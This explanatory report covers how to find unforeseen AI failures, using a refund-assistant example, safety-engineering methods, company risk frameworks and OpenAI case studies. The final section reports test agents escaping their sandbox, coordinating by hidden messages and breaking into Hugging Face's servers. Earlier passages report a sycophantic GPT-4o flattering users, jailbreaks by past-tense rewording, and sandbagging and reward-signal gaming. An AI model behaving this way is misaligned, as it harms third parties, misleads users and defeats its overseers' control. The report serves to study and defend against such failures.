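# Anticipating unforeseen failures of AI systems: written scenarios and automated discovery

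## What makes a failure unforeseen, and two ways to look for it

Developers test AI systems before release and build protections around them. They usually start by listing ways the system could go wrong, then design tests and protections for those failures. The list is never complete. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conclude that testing before release cannot anticipate every way in which a general-purpose AI model will fail, because people use such models for so many things. (A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, as the models behind chatbots do.) Failures outside the list may stay hidden until a user runs into them. To find them earlier, people can think up and try more situations, or a program can generate many situations, run them and pick out the ones that go badly. Safety engineers for cars, aircraft and robots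 use both methods, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### The refund assistant and the basic terms

In an invented example, a small online shop connects a general-purpose language model to its customer e-mail. The assistant reads each message, looks up the order, writes a reply and refunds the customer's card if the shop's rules allow it. The rules allow refunds within 30 days of delivery, up to the price paid, and an employee must approve any refund over £100. Nobody at the shop trained the model or can predict how it will handle a message unlike the ones they had in mind.

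In engineering, a *failure* is a system's inability to do its job, or to do it within set limits. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes this definition from an international vocabulary standard. The definition fits the case where the assistant refunds £80 to somebody who never placed an order, but it fits less well where nobody set a limit, and Khlaaf stresses that a system can harm people while meeting its specification. Unforeseen failures need a wider definition, in which a failure is any occasion when the system does something that its developer, its users or the people it affects have good reason to object to, whether or not a written requirement forbids it.

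A *failure mode* is a recurring way of going wrong. If the assistant pays out whenever a message contains a forged approval note from the shop's manager, that pattern is the failure mode and each payment is an instance of it.

A *guardrail* is a protection around or inside a system, such as a filter, a refusal rule, a permission limit or a monitor. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, also counts prompts that require a person's approval before a risky action. The shop's £100 rule is a guardrail of this kind.

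*Scenario-based testing* means running a system through situations that people have imagined and written down beforehand, as when the shop's staff write 200 e-mails about late parcels and wrong sizes and check every reply. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), a paper on robots and other autonomous machines, separates three levels of detail. A scenario can be a description in words (a customer wants money back for a gift), a set of ranges (a price between £5 and £500, up to 60 days since delivery), or a concrete case with every value filled in. People can supply the descriptions and the ranges, but there are far too many concrete cases to write by hand. The danger also often lies in a combination of conditions. For example, an obstacle in a robot's path may be harmless unless other obstacles stand in particular places.

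*Adversarial testing* uses inputs that a person or program has chosen to make the system fail. For example, a tester might reword a rejected refund request until the system grants the refund. *Red teaming* is adversarial testing by people who play an attacker or a difficult user, such as an employee posing as a dishonest customer. Usage varies, and Bengio and colleagues also apply the term to automated attackers. *Automated discovery* uses a program or an AI model to generate situations, run them and pick out failures. Such a program might send 10,000 e-mails to a copy of the assistant overnight and pick out 40 suspicious replies for a person to read.

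### Trigger, behaviour and harm

An *unforeseen failure* is one whose trigger, behaviour or harm nobody had listed when the developer tested the system and designed its guardrails. The trigger is what sets the failure off, the behaviour is what the system does, and the harm is why it matters. Khlaaf's template for hazard analysis has similar columns. In one entry, about a program that classifies skin cancers, the trigger is use on non-white skin, the hazard is training data that does not properly represent some groups, and the effect is a cancer misclassified as benign.

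A trigger, a behaviour or a harm can be missing from the list while the other two are on it. Developers have long expected users to ask for dangerous instructions, and they train models to refuse. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past this training with rewordings as simple as putting the request in the past tense. The trigger was new, but the behaviour and the harm were already familiar.

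The same report describes an experiment in which the behaviour was the surprise. Researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them on additional data) to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, confirming users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability. Bad medical advice was already a well-known harm, but a developer who wanted only to change a model's tone would also have made it less accurate, and the benchmark scores would not have shown the drop.

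A failure can be unforeseen even when the behaviour is well known, because nobody has anticipated the harm it could cause. Language models sometimes get facts wrong, and a company may measure how often and accept the rate as tolerable for its own product. But many companies build on the same few models, so one fault can affect health care, finance and other sectors at the same time. A company that assesses only its own product has little reason to record this wider harm.

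The refund assistant could fail in each of these ways. A customer might word a request in a new way and get a refund that the rules forbid. The assistant might disclose one customer's address to another while explaining a decision, which none of the staff had thought to check for. Or it might settle thirty complaints about the same overheating charger, each with a polite reply and a correct refund that would pass a test of the refund rules, so that no employee notices the shop is selling a fire hazard.

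These differences matter for judging a search method, because most methods require the tester to name at least one of the three in advance. A tester who has named the behaviour "pays without a valid order" can search for new triggers for a year and never find the charger case.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, bases its standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, on the difference between known and unknown situations. The standard covers vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, for example because the software cannot correctly perceive what is around the car, while a separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and the specific conditions that turn it into dangerous behaviour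 a triggering condition. A draft of the standard (ISO, 2021) gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because of a gap in the specification. A note in the draft adds that such a gap may be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life, so "unknown" always means unknown to particular people at a particular time.

Every relevant situation falls into one of four areas. The table below follows the numbering in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). The examples apply the scheme to the refund assistant.

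| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a customer returns a jacket in the wrong size; staff have tested this and the reply is right | Area 2: a forged note from the manager produces a refund; staff know this and are working on it |
| Unknown | Area 4: a customer writes in Welsh; nobody has tried it, and the assistant copes | Area 3: a kind of message that nobody has tried produces a wrong payment |

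*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the developer's duties in each area. In area 2, the developer explicitly evaluates the risk and modifies the vehicle's functions until that risk is acceptable. In area 3, the developer has to rely on statistical testing, with a strategy that brings the probability of dangerous behaviour down to an agreed level. Discovery moves a situation from area 3 to area 2, and a successful repair moves it on to area 1. Over repeated rounds, the unknown hazardous area should shrink until the remaining risk is low enough to accept. ISO also requires a process for monitoring vehicles on the road, since hazards that nobody had identified may still turn up after release.

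Reichenbächer and colleagues, following the standard, note that the size of an area represents the number of situations in it, not how dangerous they are. Risk also depends on how often a situation occurs and how bad the result is. Removing a thousand rare and trivial hazards may therefore improve a vehicle's safety less than finding one that is common and deadly.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

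Much of this applies to language models. They can fail without any broken part, and their failures have triggering conditions. Known and unknown conditions need separate arguments, and monitoring has to continue after release. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) proposed extending the standard's idea to AI systems in general, with the caveat that the intended function depends on the application.

The difficulty starts with specifying the conditions of use. A vehicle's developer works from an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which the system has to function safely, such as types of road, weather and time of day. Experts traditionally write it by hand early in development, and according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) it remains hard to define. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges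 that, even with a domain defined, nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. Testers can still use the domain to decide what to sample from.

General-purpose models have no such boundary. Users can type anything, in any language, for any purpose. A model's abilities emerge from training in ways that developers cannot predict, and its risks change when somebody fine-tunes it, adds software around it or deploys it in a new setting, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out. A claim to have tested 90 percent of the relevant situations would be meaningless, because nobody knows what the full set of situations is.

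Khlaaf considers evaluating such models "intractable" for this reason and proposes a separate operational design domain for each application. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, and no procedure exists for certifying vehicles in general. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. On that view, many safety-critical jobs should go to simpler systems that engineers can analyse.

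Khlaaf's remedy partly helps the shop. The owner can write down the application, the users, the tools and what is at stake (money and customers' data), and can then see many of the possible harms. But the owner can't list everything customers might put in an e-mail, and the model behind the assistant can do much more than handle refunds. Defining a domain for each application therefore narrows the range of possible harms much more than the range of possible triggers.

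Another difference is that ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, though it covers misuse that a developer can reasonably foresee. The draft's example of abuse is a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. For the refund assistant, dishonest customers are one of the main concerns. Attackers also weaken the statistical argument, which relies on how often situations arise in ordinary traffic, because they search for rare inputs on purpose and repeat the ones that work.

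Vehicle engineers also start with a much clearer idea of the harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) finds a general assumption in the standard that losses will come mainly from crashes. If that assumption is right, the trigger is the main unknown for vehicles. With a general-purpose model, the behaviour and the harm may be just as unknown as the trigger.

### The loop behind automated search

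*Uncovering Hazards Using Multi-Objective Optimization to Explore the Faulty State-Space*, by Girshfeld, Hulse and Irshad, contrasts the usual practice of designers talking through possible failure paths with a computer search for paths the team would not have thought of. Their evidence comes from engineering models, such as one of a small autonomous rover. In earlier work, they sampled the possible fault states exhaustively. This revealed more distinct failure paths than manual listing did, but it took a lot of computation and produced many near-duplicates, a weakness that later search methods try to correct.

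In an automated search for failures of an AI system, a *generator* proposes an input x, the *target* (the system under test) returns an answer y = T(x), and a *judge* assigns a score s = J(x, y). The judge can be a person, a program or another model. The search saves the pair (x, y) if s passes the tester's threshold. In the simplest version, the generator draws inputs at random and never receives the scores. More elaborate versions feed the scores back to the generator, so that the next input either resembles one that nearly caused a failure or explores an area the search has not yet covered.

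Hodge and colleagues built a loop of this kind for autonomous machines, small enough to run on a laptop. One language model writes a scenario from the safety requirements and from descriptions of the machine and its surroundings. A second model criticises the scenario so that the first can refine it. A simulator runs the refined scenario and records measurements, and the program either varies a scenario that exposed an edge case or tries something new. Afterwards the researchers group the results to see which weaknesses recur and what triggers them.

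For the refund assistant, the generator might begin with an e-mail claiming that a parcel never arrived. The assistant finds a delivery record and declines, and the judge, which compares payments with the order book, scores the attempt 0. The generator then adds a forwarded message from the courier. The assistant apologises and offers to reconsider, and the judge scores this 0.4. On the third attempt, the forwarded message includes the manager's name, the assistant pays £80, and the judge scores it 1. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester would send the same e-mail many times to estimate its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to that input shows the behaviour.

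In that search, the shop had named the behaviour and the harm beforehand, and the program found the trigger. The same judge would give 0 to a reply that rightly declines a refund but also reveals another customer's address. To catch that failure, somebody has to give the judge a broader question, such as whether the shop's owner would object to anything in the reply. Checking the order book cannot settle that question, and two careful people may answer it differently.

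## Listing the failures that can be foreseen and building guardrails from the list

The owner of the online shop can foresee many of the refund assistant's failures before it answers its first e-mail. To make a useful list of them, the owner starts with the outcomes to avoid, then works out a test and a guardrail for each one.

1. **State the losses.** A loss is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept, described without its cause. The shop might pay money it does not owe, a customer might not get money the shop does owe, or a customer's address might reach a stranger.
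2. **List the hazards.** A hazard is a condition of the system that leads to a loss if circumstances turn out badly. For example, the assistant may discuss an order without knowing whether the sender placed it. This does no harm while every sender is honest. Reversing the hazard gives a rule: the assistant must not discuss an order until it knows that the sender placed it.
3. **Write scenarios.** Somebody finds an order number on a discarded label, writes in from an unknown e-mail address and asks the assistant to confirm where the parcel went.
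4. **Turn each scenario into a test with a pass mark.** Staff write 50 versions of this e-mail and send each one 20 times. The assistant passes if none of the 1,000 replies contains the address. Staff also need a pass mark for honest customers, such as 98 correct answers to 100 genuine questions about deliveries. Otherwise an assistant that refused to discuss any order would pass.
5. **Attach a guardrail.** A small program compares the sender's e-mail address with the one on the order and withholds the delivery address from the model if they differ. The model can't disclose an address it never received, however persuasive the message. Staff then repeat both tests with the guardrail in place.

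This procedure leaves open how anybody thinks of the hazards. Safety engineers have methods that make the thinking more systematic.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists how each component of a system could fail and what would follow. The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst, for severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the team expects the failure) and detection (how easily the failure would slip past existing checks). The team multiplies the three scores to get the *risk priority number*, which ranges from 1 to 1,000, and traditionally works on the failure modes with the highest numbers first. The table uses invented scores for the refund assistant.

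| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Accepts a forged approval note | Shop pays a refund it does not owe | 4 | 9 | 3 | 108 |
| Order lookup | Returns another customer's record | Reply discloses a home address | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
| Payment service | Rejects a valid refund | Customer waits for the money | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

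The forged note and the disclosed address both score 108, although the note costs the shop some money and the address could lead a violent former partner to a customer's home.

The main objection to multiplying the scores is that they only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the team had given the forged note a severity of 5 instead of 4, the three severities would still be in the same order, but the note would come first with 135. If the team had instead given the disclosed address 10 rather than 9, the order of severities would again be unchanged, but the address would come first with 120. The priority therefore depends on arbitrary choices of number. The 2019 joint handbook of the American and German car-industry associations replaced the product with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight.

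Occurrence is especially hard to score for a language model. A new model has no history of failures comparable to a pump manufacturer's records of past breakdowns, and dishonest customers repeat any trick that works. Listing the failure modes by hand is also hard work, which Girshfeld and colleagues call "tedious and error-prone".

FMEA works well for faults within a single component, but it helps much less with accidents in which every component works as intended.

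### System-theoretic process analysis

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts from the commands that people and programs give one another. Its main text is the *STPA Handbook* by the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the method: some properties of a complex system come from how its parts interact, so engineers who study the parts separately will miss them.

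*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the analysis into four steps: defining its purpose, modeling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and identifying loss scenarios. Defining the purpose means naming the losses and hazards and setting the system's boundary.

The team draws the control structure as a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In the shop, the owner sets the refund rules and can pause all refunds. An employee approves refunds over £100, the assistant orders refunds, and the payment service carries them out. The assistant gets its information from the order record and the customers' e-mails.

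Each command is a *control action*. The team asks whether it could be dangerous to withhold the action, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

| Question | Unsafe control action | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld? | Assistant does not refund a customer who returned the goods on day 12 | Customer does not get money the shop owes |
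| Given? | Assistant refunds an order on day 45 | Shop pays money it does not owe |
| Mistimed? | Assistant refunds an order while an earlier refund is still missing from the record | Shop pays twice |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long? | Owner pauses refunds during a wave of fraud and lifts the pause before staff have fixed the weakness | Shop pays more false claims |

A well-formed entry names the controller, the action, whether the controller gives or withholds it, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives the example of a computer that commands a car's gearbox to shift into park while the car is moving. The circumstances are essential because the same command is harmless when the car is stopped.

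JASA (2025), a Japanese association for embedded systems, advises practitioners to wait until the last step to ask whether an entry is realistic, though they may drop an obviously impossible entry earlier if they note the reason. It also warns that people who skip the questions and just look at the diagram for ideas may think one-sidedly and leave large gaps.

In the last step, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. The double refund, for example, could begin when a customer returns a £60 kettle and the assistant refunds it at ten in the morning. The order record copies payments from the payment service only once a night, so when the customer writes at three in the afternoon that no money has arrived, the assistant finds no refund in the record and pays another £60. Both payments are under £100, so no employee sees them.

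Every component worked as intended. The lookup returned what the record held, the model applied the rules to it correctly, and the payment service carried out two valid commands. A careful FMEA team might still think of an outdated record, but the question about timing prompts that idea directly, while a list of broken components does not. The assistant acted on a mistaken understanding of the situation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) identifies this as a frequent cause of accidents. A suitable guardrail would check the payment service's own log before every refund.

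STPA helps to find behaviour that could cause a loss, but somebody has to name the loss first. If the owner lists only losses of money and privacy, none of the four questions leads to the overheating charger that customers keep complaining about. Once the owner adds "a product injures a customer", the question about withheld actions soon leads to a case in which the assistant receives thirty reports of a hot charger and passes none of them to staff.

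The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is encouraging but limited. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This estimate was made in hindsight and concerns a service's reliability rather than a language model's behaviour. Kim, in slides on subsea equipment, says STPA has a wider scope than FMEA, including unsafe decisions and poor coordination, but qualifies this with "theoretically".

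### Severe risks in company frameworks

The companies that build the most capable models list a few severe risks in their safety frameworks. For each risk, they define a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the risk calls for stronger protection. Mylius found in 2025 that some companies described using expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting to identify risks, but none described a systematic method such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

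Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds. Another covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The last covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, especially AI research.

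The research threshold is the closest to a numerical pass mark. Anthropic treats it as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible main cause.

Even this threshold leaves much to judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that an earlier version had been met required assessments "more subjective than we would like". On 10 November, it declared the current threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a company document dated one day earlier had put the new model Claude Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, though with uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because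 the document assessed a single model, while the declaration concerned the direction of the company's research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI was still applying this framework in September 2026, although Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming.

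OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind and quick to take effect, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These criteria keep the list short and testable, but they exclude serious dangers that nobody can yet measure. OpenAI puts some less-understood dangers into separate research categories while it develops tests for them. One such danger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

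In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this a strong incentive to sign.

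The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code deals with *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to manage them. Signatories must always assess four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The table compares these with the two companies' lists.

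| Severe risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Always assessed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No separate threshold | Research category | Always assessed |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Tracked | Always assessed |
| AI that escapes or undermines human control | Threshold for sabotage | Research categories | Always assessed |
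| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation of people on a large scale | No separate threshold | Handled outside the framework | Always assessed |

A company may address a risk that is missing from its column. Anthropic, for instance, has a separate usage policy and researches its models' effects on society. But specialists considering much the same technology have drawn up different lists, and a developer who relied on only one would leave out risks that others consider severe.

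The Code also obliges signatories to look beyond its four risks and list other possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider, among other examples, major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power. To compile the list, they draw on past incidents, near misses, experience with similar models and information from regulators. They then write scenarios for each risk they identify, test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour.

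These duties cover only some unforeseen failures. Open-ended testing is part of analysing a risk the company has already identified, so it is more likely to reveal a new trigger or behaviour than a new kind of harm. A risk outside the four counts only if it depends on the most advanced abilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely, so a shop assistant that pays twice clearly would not count.

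For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers of ability, including at least one the model has not reached. For risks outside the four, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The signatory adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for improvements in the model, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must review the framework at least once a year. The signatory chooses its own criteria but must justify them and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

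### The case for writing scenarios down

Written scenarios can cover severe harms that have never happened. Complaints can reveal common mistakes, but nobody can wait for an engineered pandemic before testing whether a model would help cause one. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. The company could set it only by reasoning through the steps an attacker would need and which of them a model could make easier, because records of past use would contain no such events.

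Writing the scenario early also commits the developer to a pass mark before the results are known, so it cannot quietly choose one that the model happens to meet. OpenAI's framework already had a Critical threshold for cybersecurity when the company tested an unreleased model called Astra in the summer of 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that level. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, and the company had to strengthen its safeguards.

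The commitment is weaker than it looks, because a company can set a threshold before it knows how it will respond when a model reaches it. A commentary on the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. Companies can also change their rules. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic once promised to reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers do not.

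Outsiders can also check a written list. The shop's insurer could read the hazard table, send the same 1,000 e-mails and compare the results with the pass mark. For the most advanced models, developers are moving towards the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

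Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its policy requires outside review when a report covers a model over the research threshold and omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version and comment publicly on the reasoning.

The hardest thing for any reviewer to check is whether the list is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats completeness as a claim that needs its own argument. One of the eight main claims in its analysis of *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Threat modelling means working out the specific ways a model could cause harm. An outside reviewer can repeat the tests for every danger on the list, but the most direct way to refute the claim is to find a serious danger that Anthropic left out.

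## How guardrails built from foreseen scenarios have missed

A developer can carefully list the failures it foresees and still protect against the wrong thing. In 2022, 2025 and 2026, OpenAI published accounts of three failures, detailed enough to trace each one from the original worry, through the guardrail, to what went wrong. Only some of the mistakes came from a lack of imagination.

### GPT-3 and the limit on length

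In June 2020, OpenAI began letting outside developers build products on GPT-3, an early large language model. The company had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018 and paid particular attention to influence operations, which are organised campaigns to mislead the public. In earlier campaigns, people had written long misleading articles by hand, and a model that could produce them in seconds would remove most of the work. OpenAI therefore capped the length of GPT-3's output, according to the company's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It also focused its customer rules and abuse-detection systems on dangers it had predicted, such as misleading political content.

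OpenAI later ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that limits on length had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short texts, which such limits don't stop, might be the greater danger because they can draw attention to existing misleading material.

OpenAI caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Some were producing spam for dubious medical products, and others were using the model to role-play racist fantasies. Neither had featured as prominently as influence operations in the company's first risk assessments. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be. The occurrence score in a failure modes and effects analysis can lead to the second mistake, because a team can list the right failure mode but rank it low after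 guessing that it will be rare.

Academic benchmarks had similar gaps. OpenAI found that they often didn't reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Some measured a single narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and some used prompts unlike the ones real users wrote. Some also left out kinds of output that tended to accompany misuse, such as erotic content. OpenAI also admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse, even after staff had seen it, because it had no clear policy on it.

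OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't judge how little the cap achieved. Staff also catch only the misuse they can recognise, and an advertisement for a miracle cure is easier to spot than a careful political campaign. The fear of disinformation may therefore still have been justified. But the episode is evidence against the cap, because it restricted one feature of an imagined attack that much of the real misuse did not need. The refund assistant's £100 rule has the same weakness, since a dishonest customer can make many smaller claims.

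### GPT-4o and the missing test for sycophancy

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

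*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation for *The New York Times*, reports that a researcher had already described the risk of sycophancy in 2021 and that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it.

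Those tests were extensive. OpenAI put each new version through fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff talked with it to judge how it felt in use, which they called a "vibe check". Safety tests, which could block a release, covered some sensitive subjects such as suicide but looked mostly for direct harm by a malicious user. A sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users.

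The problem began in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which several *reward signals* score the model's answers and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The double refund also came from a combination of parts that had each seemed sound.

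The results of the fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that these users were also more likely to come back to it every day. The exception was the vibe check, in which some of the expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the journalists that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

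The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure because it measured whether users liked the answers, and OpenAI had just trained the model towards answers that users like. More flattery would improve both the training score and the test result. The online shop could make the same mistake if it judged a new version of its assistant by customers' ratings, since customers would give excellent ratings to an assistant that paid every claim.

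Users exposed the problem within days by complaining of absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

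Slower harms were harder to notice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. An update used for only a few days cannot explain all of these cases. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. As with GPT-3, OpenAI had directed its monitoring at the dangers it expected. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet begun searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

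By August 2025, OpenAI had a test for sycophancy in which a lower score means less of it. Its new main chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal, so the model might simply have learned to satisfy the scorer on test questions. Early measurements on real conversations are more informative, and they showed sycophancy falling by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. Nothing technical seems to have prevented OpenAI from building a sycophancy test before April.

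### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test was *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real security flaws in popular software. In each task, an agent receives proof that a flaw exists and has to turn it into a working attack. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

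OpenAI had foreseen that agents might try to reach systems outside the test. Its technical report lists uncontrolled network traffic and forbidden destinations among the risks its controls addressed. The main guardrail was a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. Agents in it had no direct internet access and could download software packages only through an internal service. OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone.

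OpenAI deliberately kept other safeguards off because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a model that refuses to write attacks scores badly however capable it is. OpenAI (2026) explained this choice when it first disclosed the incident.

The agents found ways to message one another, reach the internet and enter Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on dozens of servers there and obtained a limited amount of private data. The table follows OpenAI's chronology.

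| Date (2026) | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | In training, an agent whose task requires online files tries to reach the internet and fails | None reported |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
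| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run | Staff trace the activity to the agents and their message board, but advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | The agents' activity knocks the software service offline | Staff open a security incident on 5 July, repair the service and resume cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | None reported |
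| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and discloses it on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and discloses its role |

OpenAI did not know about the break-in until about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data.

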